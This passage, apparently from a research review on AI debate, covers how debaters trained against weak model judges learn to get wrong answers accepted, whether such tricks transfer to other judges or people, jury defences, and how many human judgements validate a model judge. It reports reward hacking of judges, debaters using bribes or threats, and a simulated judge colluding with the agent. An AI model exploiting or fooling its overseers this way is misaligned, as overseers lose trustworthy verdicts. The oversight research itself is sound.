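| Judge | Quality | Wrong answers accepted, at first → later | Fooled fraction | Model's accuracy on new problems |
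|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |

Under the weakest judge in the table, the model ended up giving almost no right answers, yet the judge approved nearly all its work. Most of the wrong solutions that fooled judges read fluently and looked ordinary but had a bad setup or an arithmetic slip. In one, every step was correct until the last sum, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

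Across the 12 combinations, judge quality and fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so better judges tended to be less deeply fooled. The correlation between fooled fraction and the gap between judge and model was −0.30, which is compatible with no relation. One planned comparison also went against the idea that a larger gap protects the judge. The gap was larger between the 3-billion-parameter judge and the 0.5-billion-parameter model than between the 7-billion-parameter judge and the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but training fooled the smaller judge 3.5 times sooner.

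Even so, Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. The interval for the difference between the two correlations, −0.95 to 0.00, reaches zero. The design also hardly covers the case that matters most for oversight, in which the judge is weaker than the model in training. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the judge was at least as large as that model. The one smaller judge came from a different family, could solve about as many problems as the model it judged, and could hardly have been fooled more deeply than the comparison judge.

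The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning, and each combination had only two to four runs. The models may also have been too small to learn much from any reward. When Wang rewarded right answers directly, the larger model gained about five percentage points, but the smaller model showed no clear improvement. The smaller model's flat accuracy under the Qwen2.5-7B judge is therefore weak evidence against that judge.

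Wang and the DeepMind team both found that making the judge worse made it easier to hack. If experimenters imitate an uninformed person by using a small model as the judge, or by restricting a strong one, debaters will therefore exploit the judge sooner. A person who doesn't know the subject may not be as easy to exploit, so a training run that fails with a weak judge might not fail with a person.

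### Do the tricks work on other judges?

A debater that has learned to exploit a quirk of one model judge may not mislead other judges, but one that has learned to make wrong answers convincing in general could mislead people too.

Testing the debater on new questions won't distinguish these cases. In the DeepMind experiment, training against the judge raised the reward on new problems almost as much as on the training problems, whereas training on the answer key left a much larger difference. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. A trick that convinces the judge on the training questions will therefore probably work on new ones, as long as the judge is the same.

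The experimenter needs a held-out judge whose verdicts weren't used to optimise the debaters. Comparing how many wrong answers the training judge and the held-out judge accept before and after training shows how well tricks learned against the first work on the second. The table gives three hypothetical outcomes.

| What the debater learned | Training judge | Held-out model judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
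| A quirk of one judge | 20% → 70% | 20% → 22% | 20% → 21% |
| Something that fools models | 20% → 70% | 20% → 60% | 20% → 25% |
| Something that fools everyone | 20% → 70% | 20% → 60% | 20% → 55% |

Counting only wrong answers keeps real improvement in the debater from confusing the comparison. A held-out model judge can distinguish the first outcome from the other two, but distinguishing the second from the third requires human judges. Researchers also can't use the held-out judge's verdicts to make any decisions about the debater. If they save ten versions of the debater and keep the one that this judge rates highest, its verdicts have become part of the optimisation.

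Evidence on transfer between judges is mixed. Wang gave Llama-3.2-3B wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18. Those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges fooled Llama more often, with fractions of 0.07 to 0.36, though correct answers that the marking software misread as wrong partly inflate this range. Wang also cites an earlier study by Zhou in which such errors carried over to judges from other families. For persuasion in general, transfer can be beneficial. When Khan and colleagues used a GPT-4 judge to select arguments, other model judges became more accurate too.

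Even models from different companies share many errors, so when a held-out model accepts an argument that the training judge accepted, that is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. Disagreement is more informative, because if the held-out model rejects the argument, something is probably wrong with the argument or with one of the judges.

#### People as the judges being hacked

Replacing the model judge with people would not remove the problem. Wang cites *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of training on human feedback by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, for the finding that reinforcement learning can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. That training optimised for human approval, so the finding doesn't show that tricks learned against a model also work on people.

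People may also fail to notice that a debater has manipulated them. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment, one debater used a rhetorical trick. Only two of the eight judges who based their verdicts on inconsistencies in the debate sided with that debater, compared with 119 of the other 188. When asked afterwards, only 55 of those 188 could identify which debater had used the trick. Eight people are too few for a firm comparison, but the larger group's answers show that asking participants whether a debater manipulated them would be a poor test for judge hacking.

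### Rare errors and chosen questions

A judge that is right 99% of the time may still be unsafe, because debaters have some influence over what it has to decide. Suppose Alice and Bob again debate how many primes there are, this time below 100, and the judge tests small numbers reliably except that it takes 91, which is 7 × 13, for a prime. The answer is 25, and Alice claims 26. She gives counts that are correct except that they include 91. Bob names the false half each time until the dispute narrows to 91, where the judge rules in Alice's favour. The judge is wrong about only one number in a hundred, but Alice wins every time if she knows which one it is.

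Training doesn't require Alice to understand the judge in this way. If she picks her false prime at random, she wins only when she happens to choose 91, so the reward makes her more likely to choose it again.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) anticipated this problem. It warns of failures that arise when the judge is "imperfect in predictable ways", and compares exploiting a weakness in a human judge to exploiting a bug in a program. It also mentions bribes and threats, which work if the judge believes them, even if the debater can't carry them out.

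*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* looks for a protocol that tolerates such errors. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to establish a statement, while Bob tries to refute her and may change some of the judge's answers. A dishonest Alice can no longer rely on the judge's one mistake about 91, because Bob could reverse it. An honest Alice presumably has to find an argument that still works when a few of the judge's answers are wrong. The assumption needs to be tested with people, and it doesn't cover known errors such as a preference for long speeches, which experimenters have to deal with separately, for instance with a word limit.

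#### Whether a jury helps

Another possible defence is to use several judges instead of one. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2026 according to which a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries may help. The prime-number game shows why the judges need to make different mistakes. If one judge mistakes 91 for a prime, a second mistakes 87 and a third mistakes 51, a majority vote is still right about every number, so Alice can't pass off a false prime. If all three are wrong about 91, the jury is no better than a single judge.

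Combining current model judges into a jury seems to add little accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-member juries that could be formed from five small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (89.55%), because the strongest judges made most of the same mistakes. A jury of models with very different weaknesses might do better, but choosing one would require knowing which questions each model gets wrong.

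How the jury combines its scores also matters once debaters are optimising against it. Suppose three judges give a wrong answer scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. If a debater learns to manipulate only the third judge and raises its score to 1.0, the average rises from 0.37 to 0.57, which turns a rejection into an acceptance, but the median stays at 0.4. *RoPoLL* notes that, more generally, one corrupted judge can bias an averaged panel without limit when scores are unbounded, and proposes a way of combining scores that tolerates corruption in up to half of the panel.

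That protection assumes that the other half of the panel is sound. Debaters trained against a median would gain nothing from exploiting one judge's quirk, so the reward would favour arguments that fool two judges at once. Those arguments would also be the most likely to fool a held-out model judge. Neither *SLMJury* nor *RoPoLL* trained debaters against its panels, so it is unknown how long a jury would remain reliable under such training.

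## How many human judgements does it take to check a model judge?

Experimenters need human judgements to test whether arguments that fool a model judge would also fool people. The minimum number they need depends on whether they are checking level, ranking or trend agreement.

The number of judgements needed to estimate how accurate people are depends on the margin of error the experimenter chooses. If people are right about 80% of the time, a 95% margin of about five percentage points either way takes 250 judgements, and a margin of three points takes about 680. Small samples are much less informative than they seem. In each of the two NYU code pilots, debates scored eight right out of ten, which is compatible with a true accuracy of anything from 49% to 94%.

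For a ranking, the experimenter has to tell two accuracies apart. The usual aim is an 80% chance (the study's power) of finding a real difference statistically significant at the 5% level. For two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, this takes roughly

judgements per condition = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 7.85 follows from the choice of 80% and 5%.

| Accuracies to tell apart | Judgements per condition |
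|---|---|
| 76% and 54% | 70 |
| 88% and 78% | 220 |
| 70% and 60% | 350 |
| 89% and 85% | 1,100 |

The first two rows show how GPT-4-Turbo and people scored after debate and consultancy in Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiment. An experimenter who used the model's 22-point gap between debate and consultancy to plan the human study would collect 70 judgements per protocol. Because the gap for people was only ten points, that study would have little more than a one-in-three chance of a significant result, and a non-significant one might look like evidence that people and models disagree.

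Detecting trends takes the largest samples, because better debaters may change human accuracy by only a few points. The last row covers a rise from 85% to 89%. Checking whether debate's lead over consultancy grows also takes many judgements. Confirming that the lead has doubled from 10 points to 20 takes around 670 in each of four conditions.

Choosing the best of many protocols is harder than comparing two. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tried eight prompts for sorting customer-support messages. The prompt that scored highest on 20 test messages was the wrong choice 43% of the time. Choosing among eight debate protocols with 20 human judgements each would probably be no more reliable.

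### Judgements that count for less

These figures assume that every judgement is independent. Judgements on the same question are not, because a hard question is hard for everyone. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, which, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains, expresses the loss as a smaller effective sample:

effective number = number of judgements / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

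Here *m* is the number of judgements per question and *r* is the correlation between judgements on the same question. Khan and colleagues' main test had 953 judgements on 47 questions, or about 20 per question. If *r* were 0.1, those would estimate a level about as precisely as 325 independent judgements. Doubling the judgements per question would raise that number only to 385, while spreading the original 953 over twice as many questions would raise it to almost 500.

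Shared questions are less of a problem for rankings. If people judge each question under both protocols, its difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison.

The same formula applies to several judgements by one person. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment made no mistakes in 36 debates, which is strong evidence about those two people but weak evidence about anyone else. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each participant a single debate, but had few people in each condition. When they asked participants about a subject related to the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The rise was far from statistically significant (*p* = 1.0), although the paper's introduction describes it as debate's benefit carrying over. Distinguishing 58% from 50% with separate groups would take about 600 people in each.

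Model judges are cheap to add, but they tend to repeat each other's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A unanimous panel of models therefore still needs to be checked against human judgements.

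### Correcting many model verdicts with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference combines a large set of model verdicts with a small set of human ones. The model judges every transcript, people judge a random subset, and the difference between them on that subset corrects the model's overall score. In the form given by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), with accuracy as the quantity of interest,

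estimated human accuracy = model accuracy on all transcripts − (model accuracy on shared subset − human accuracy on shared subset)

Suppose a model is right on 76% of 4,000 debates. People judge 200 of them and are right on 87%, while the model is right on 74% of the same 200. The estimate of people's accuracy on all 4,000 is 76 − (74 − 87) = 89%. The model can be far less accurate than people without biasing this estimate.

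The model's contribution is modest. People alone gave an estimate of 87%, and the model added a hint that the 200 debates were slightly harder than the rest. If people and the model find different debates hard, that hint is mostly noise. Newer versions therefore give it a weight, *w*:

estimated human accuracy = human accuracy on shared subset + *w* × (model accuracy on all transcripts − model accuracy on shared subset)

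A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. Let ρ be the correlation, across transcripts, between whether the person is right and whether the model is right. With the best weight, *h* human judgements and *N* transcripts in total, Arawjo gives

effective number of human judgements = *h* / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *h* / *N*))

With a correlation of 0.5 and a very large number of transcripts, 200 human judgements combined with the model's give as precise an estimate as about 267 (200 / 0.75) human judgements alone. Without the weight, there would be no gain at this correlation if people and the model were equally accurate.

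The correlation in debate experiments may be lower still. After debates about COVID-19, people and GPT-4o without a persona were each right about 70% of the time and gave the same verdict in 67.9% of cases. This implies a correlation of about 0.24, at which adding the model's verdicts to 200 human judgements gives the same precision as 212 human judgements alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. GPT-4o's would be 0.06. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a test in which models' preferences were only weakly correlated with people's, and the weighted version improved results only marginally. The paper's own method, which first identifies the comparisons where models' preferences match people's, did significantly better.

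In simulations, Arawjo found that skipping the correction can be most dangerous when a model agrees closely with people. With numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect. With yes-or-no verdicts, a judge with a kappa of 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect", could produce false findings 37% of the time. This is probably because close agreement leaves little random error, so even a small bias towards one condition soon looks significant.

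The bias can also differ between protocols, so each protocol needs its own subset of human judgements. GPT-4-Turbo scored 12 points below people after debates about hidden stories and 24 points below them after consultancies. An experimenter who measured the difference only in debates and applied it to both protocols would still put debate's lead over consultancy at 22 points instead of 10.

Arawjo advises drawing the subset at random, using only other transcripts to adjust the model's instructions, and collecting at least 30 human labels per condition. Thirty labels are enough for the correction to work properly but too few for a precise estimate. If people are right 88% of the time, 30 human judgements alone give a margin of error of about 12 points.

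### Tests for replacing people

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for whether a model may take a person's place. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining people.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara judge 100 debates. With Ann left out, the model matches Ben and Cara at least as well as she does in 85 debates, and she matches them at least as well as the model does in 80. Ties count for both. The test then subtracts a chosen penalty from Ann's share, because human labels cost more. With a penalty of 0.1, the model's share of 0.85 is significantly higher than 0.80 − 0.1 = 0.70. If the shares were reversed, the model's 0.80 would still exceed 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75, but the difference would not be significant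 with 100 debates. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people in this way, after a correction for multiple comparisons. On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one model passed with some prompt.

Their test requires the same people to judge a common set of items, which is awkward for debates because few people have time to judge 50 transcripts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws at least three human verdicts per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether disagreement in the group rises by more than an allowed margin, which is 10% by default. If human agreement is 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.60 and may rise to 0.66, so agreement in the mixed group must be at least 0.34.

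Models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough, which means at least 300 human judgements. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgement for the model to preserve.

Both tests are designed for tasks where human opinion defines the right answer, and a model could pass them as a debate judge because it can already answer the questions without the debate. Suppose people are right in 88% of debates and make their mistakes independently. Two people then agree in 79% of debates, but a model that is always right agrees with each of them in 88%. The model would look like a better judge than any of the people, although it is useless as a substitute for a non-expert.

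A debate experiment needs a test that a model judge can fail by agreeing with people too much. Omar and colleagues describe an earlier procedure, the Statistical Turing Test, that checks whether human and mixed groups are equivalent. This test rejects a model that raises agreement. They consider that a drawback, but it is an advantage when choosing a substitute for non-expert human judges.

Agreement among people also helps to interpret a model's score. Yang and colleagues used kappa to compare how well models agreed with people and how well one person agreed with the rest. On one dataset, the best model scored 0.753 and people scored 0.920, so the model had room to improve. On another, the model scored 0.620 and people scored 0.562. In a debate experiment, a model scoring higher than people would be a reason to check whether it knew the answers.

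### Estimating how often the model errs

An experimenter may care most about one kind of human error, such as accepting a wrong answer. Suppose a model accepts 30% of wrong answers across thousands of debates. On a shared subset, it accepts 60% of the wrong answers that people accept and 20% of those that people reject. The share that people accept is then

(0.30 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.25

This estimate is sensitive to the 60% figure. If people judged 100 wrong answers and accepted 25, that figure would be based on only 25 cases, and the true value could be anywhere from 41% to 77%. If it were 50%, the estimate would be 33%.

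Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this instability by estimating all three rates together. They use the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two rates, and keep the estimates within those ranges. This makes the result less erratic, but biases it somewhat if a true rate lies outside its range. In their tests, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods that treated all items alike, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

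### Models trained to predict human verdicts

Researchers can also train a model judge to reach the verdicts that people would, rather than correcting it afterwards. Members of the Google DeepMind team behind the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues said they were training model judges to be better proxies for human ones, mainly to speed up research. They still expected people to judge when debate is used to align a real system, and said they would want much more validation before using models for that.

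*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives such a proxy a larger role. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one covers an AI agent that does research inside a company. The company trains the agent through debate, and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The argument requires that people's verdicts have limited systematic error relative to the truth, and that the simulation has limited systematic error relative to people's verdicts. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones.

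A model judge's errors in simulating people can add to people's own errors. If people are wrong on 5% of questions and the model differs from them on another 5%, it may be wrong on 10%. Showing that errors are rare also takes many checks. If 300 verdicts in a row contain no mistakes, that establishes, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%.

Buhl and colleagues propose testing the first claim with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where people's verdicts can be compared with known answers. They acknowledge that success there may not carry over to other fields, and that nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. On the second claim, they worry mainly that the simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They would try to rule this out by testing whether the judge model can deceive in this way.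 They do not think a strong safety argument is possible with present methods.

A proxy may also fail on questions unlike those in its training data. Debaters try new arguments during training, so their debates are likely to become less like the material that people labelled. Unfamiliar questions can also confuse people, in which case copying their judgements accurately doesn't help.

One reply is to keep the questions in deployment similar to those in training, and to keep collecting human verdicts and retraining the proxy on them. In Buhl and colleagues' plan, debates continue during deployment and the company keeps retraining the agent on the results, so the proxy could be updated alongside it. Another reply is to have the protocol decline questions that differ too much from the ones people can judge. This is safer, but it makes the method much less useful if it declines the important questions.

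Continued human labelling can show that a model judge no longer matches human judges, but not that the human judges are wrong. A commenter on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* raised this problem, asking how anyone could measure the human error rate on questions with no known answer.

Labelling also has to keep pace with training. If people had labelled 1% of the debates in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, they would have produced about five verdicts per training step. Collecting 220 verdicts would have taken 43 steps, and the judge was clearly getting worse after about 50 steps.

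A proxy may learn the habits of particular people instead of human judgement in general. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), models trained to predict individual magistrates' bail decisions did much worse on cases decided by other magistrates. Every good model also failed to predict the same 2% to 33% of each magistrate's decisions, partly because of errors in the records. Debate verdicts may vary less from person to person, because bail decisions have no known correct answers and involve personal values. Still, a test of a proxy should include both people and questions that were not in its training data.

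### A validation study

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model ranks debate and consultancy as people do. The experimenter first records 1,000 sessions of each, on the same questions, and gives people and the model identical transcripts.

About 220 independent judgements per protocol would be enough to detect a ten-point difference like the one Khan and colleagues found. Collecting 300 would leave some room for repeated judgements by the same person. The experimenter could recruit 150 people and give each two debates and two consultancies, all about different stories.

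Human judgements are especially useful where models disagree, because there the choice of model changes the verdict. Suppose three models agree on 800 of the 1,000 debates and disagree on 200, and people judge 150 from each group. If the chosen model is 5 points less accurate than people in the first group and 25 points less accurate in the second, the overall difference is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 points

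A simple average of the 300 judgements would give 15, because it would count the disputed debates too heavily. Shen and colleagues similarly divided items by the judge's confidence, and cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. People still need to judge a sample of the undisputed debates, since models can all agree on a wrong answer.

The experimenter should fix the analysis before seeing any verdicts, including the main comparison, the smallest difference that matters, the rules for excluding people, and how to handle replies that the software can't read. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, accuracy rose by up to 32 points after a debate between two model judges, but the software had counted unreadable first verdicts as votes for answer A. The researchers had kept no record of how often this happened, so they could not attribute the gain to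 debate. In the judge-hacking study, Wang locked a plan for each stage before the runs with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the document.

If the debaters are then trained, the study needs fresh transcripts and fresh human judgements after each round. Suppose the model judge scored 76% before training and people scored 88%. If training teaches the debaters to help the model judge in ways that don't help people, the model might reach 90% while people fall to 80%. Adding the old 12-point difference to the model's new score would put human accuracy at 102%. About 105 human judgements before training and 105 after are usually enough to detect a fall in human accuracy from 88% to 73%, while detecting a ten-point fall takes about 220 each time.

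### What recorded transcripts can't test

A person reading a transcript can't ask a question, request another round or look something up. In a recorded consultancy, someone else has already chosen the questions, so the study measures only how well people read an interrogation. Testing how well they conduct one requires live sessions, which rule out an exact comparison with a model.

Recorded debates also can't show how debaters would adapt to human judges. If the debaters trained against a model, having people judge the transcripts shows whether tricks that work on that model also work on people. But debaters rewarded by people might learn quite different tricks, and finding those directly would require a training run with human verdicts as the reward.
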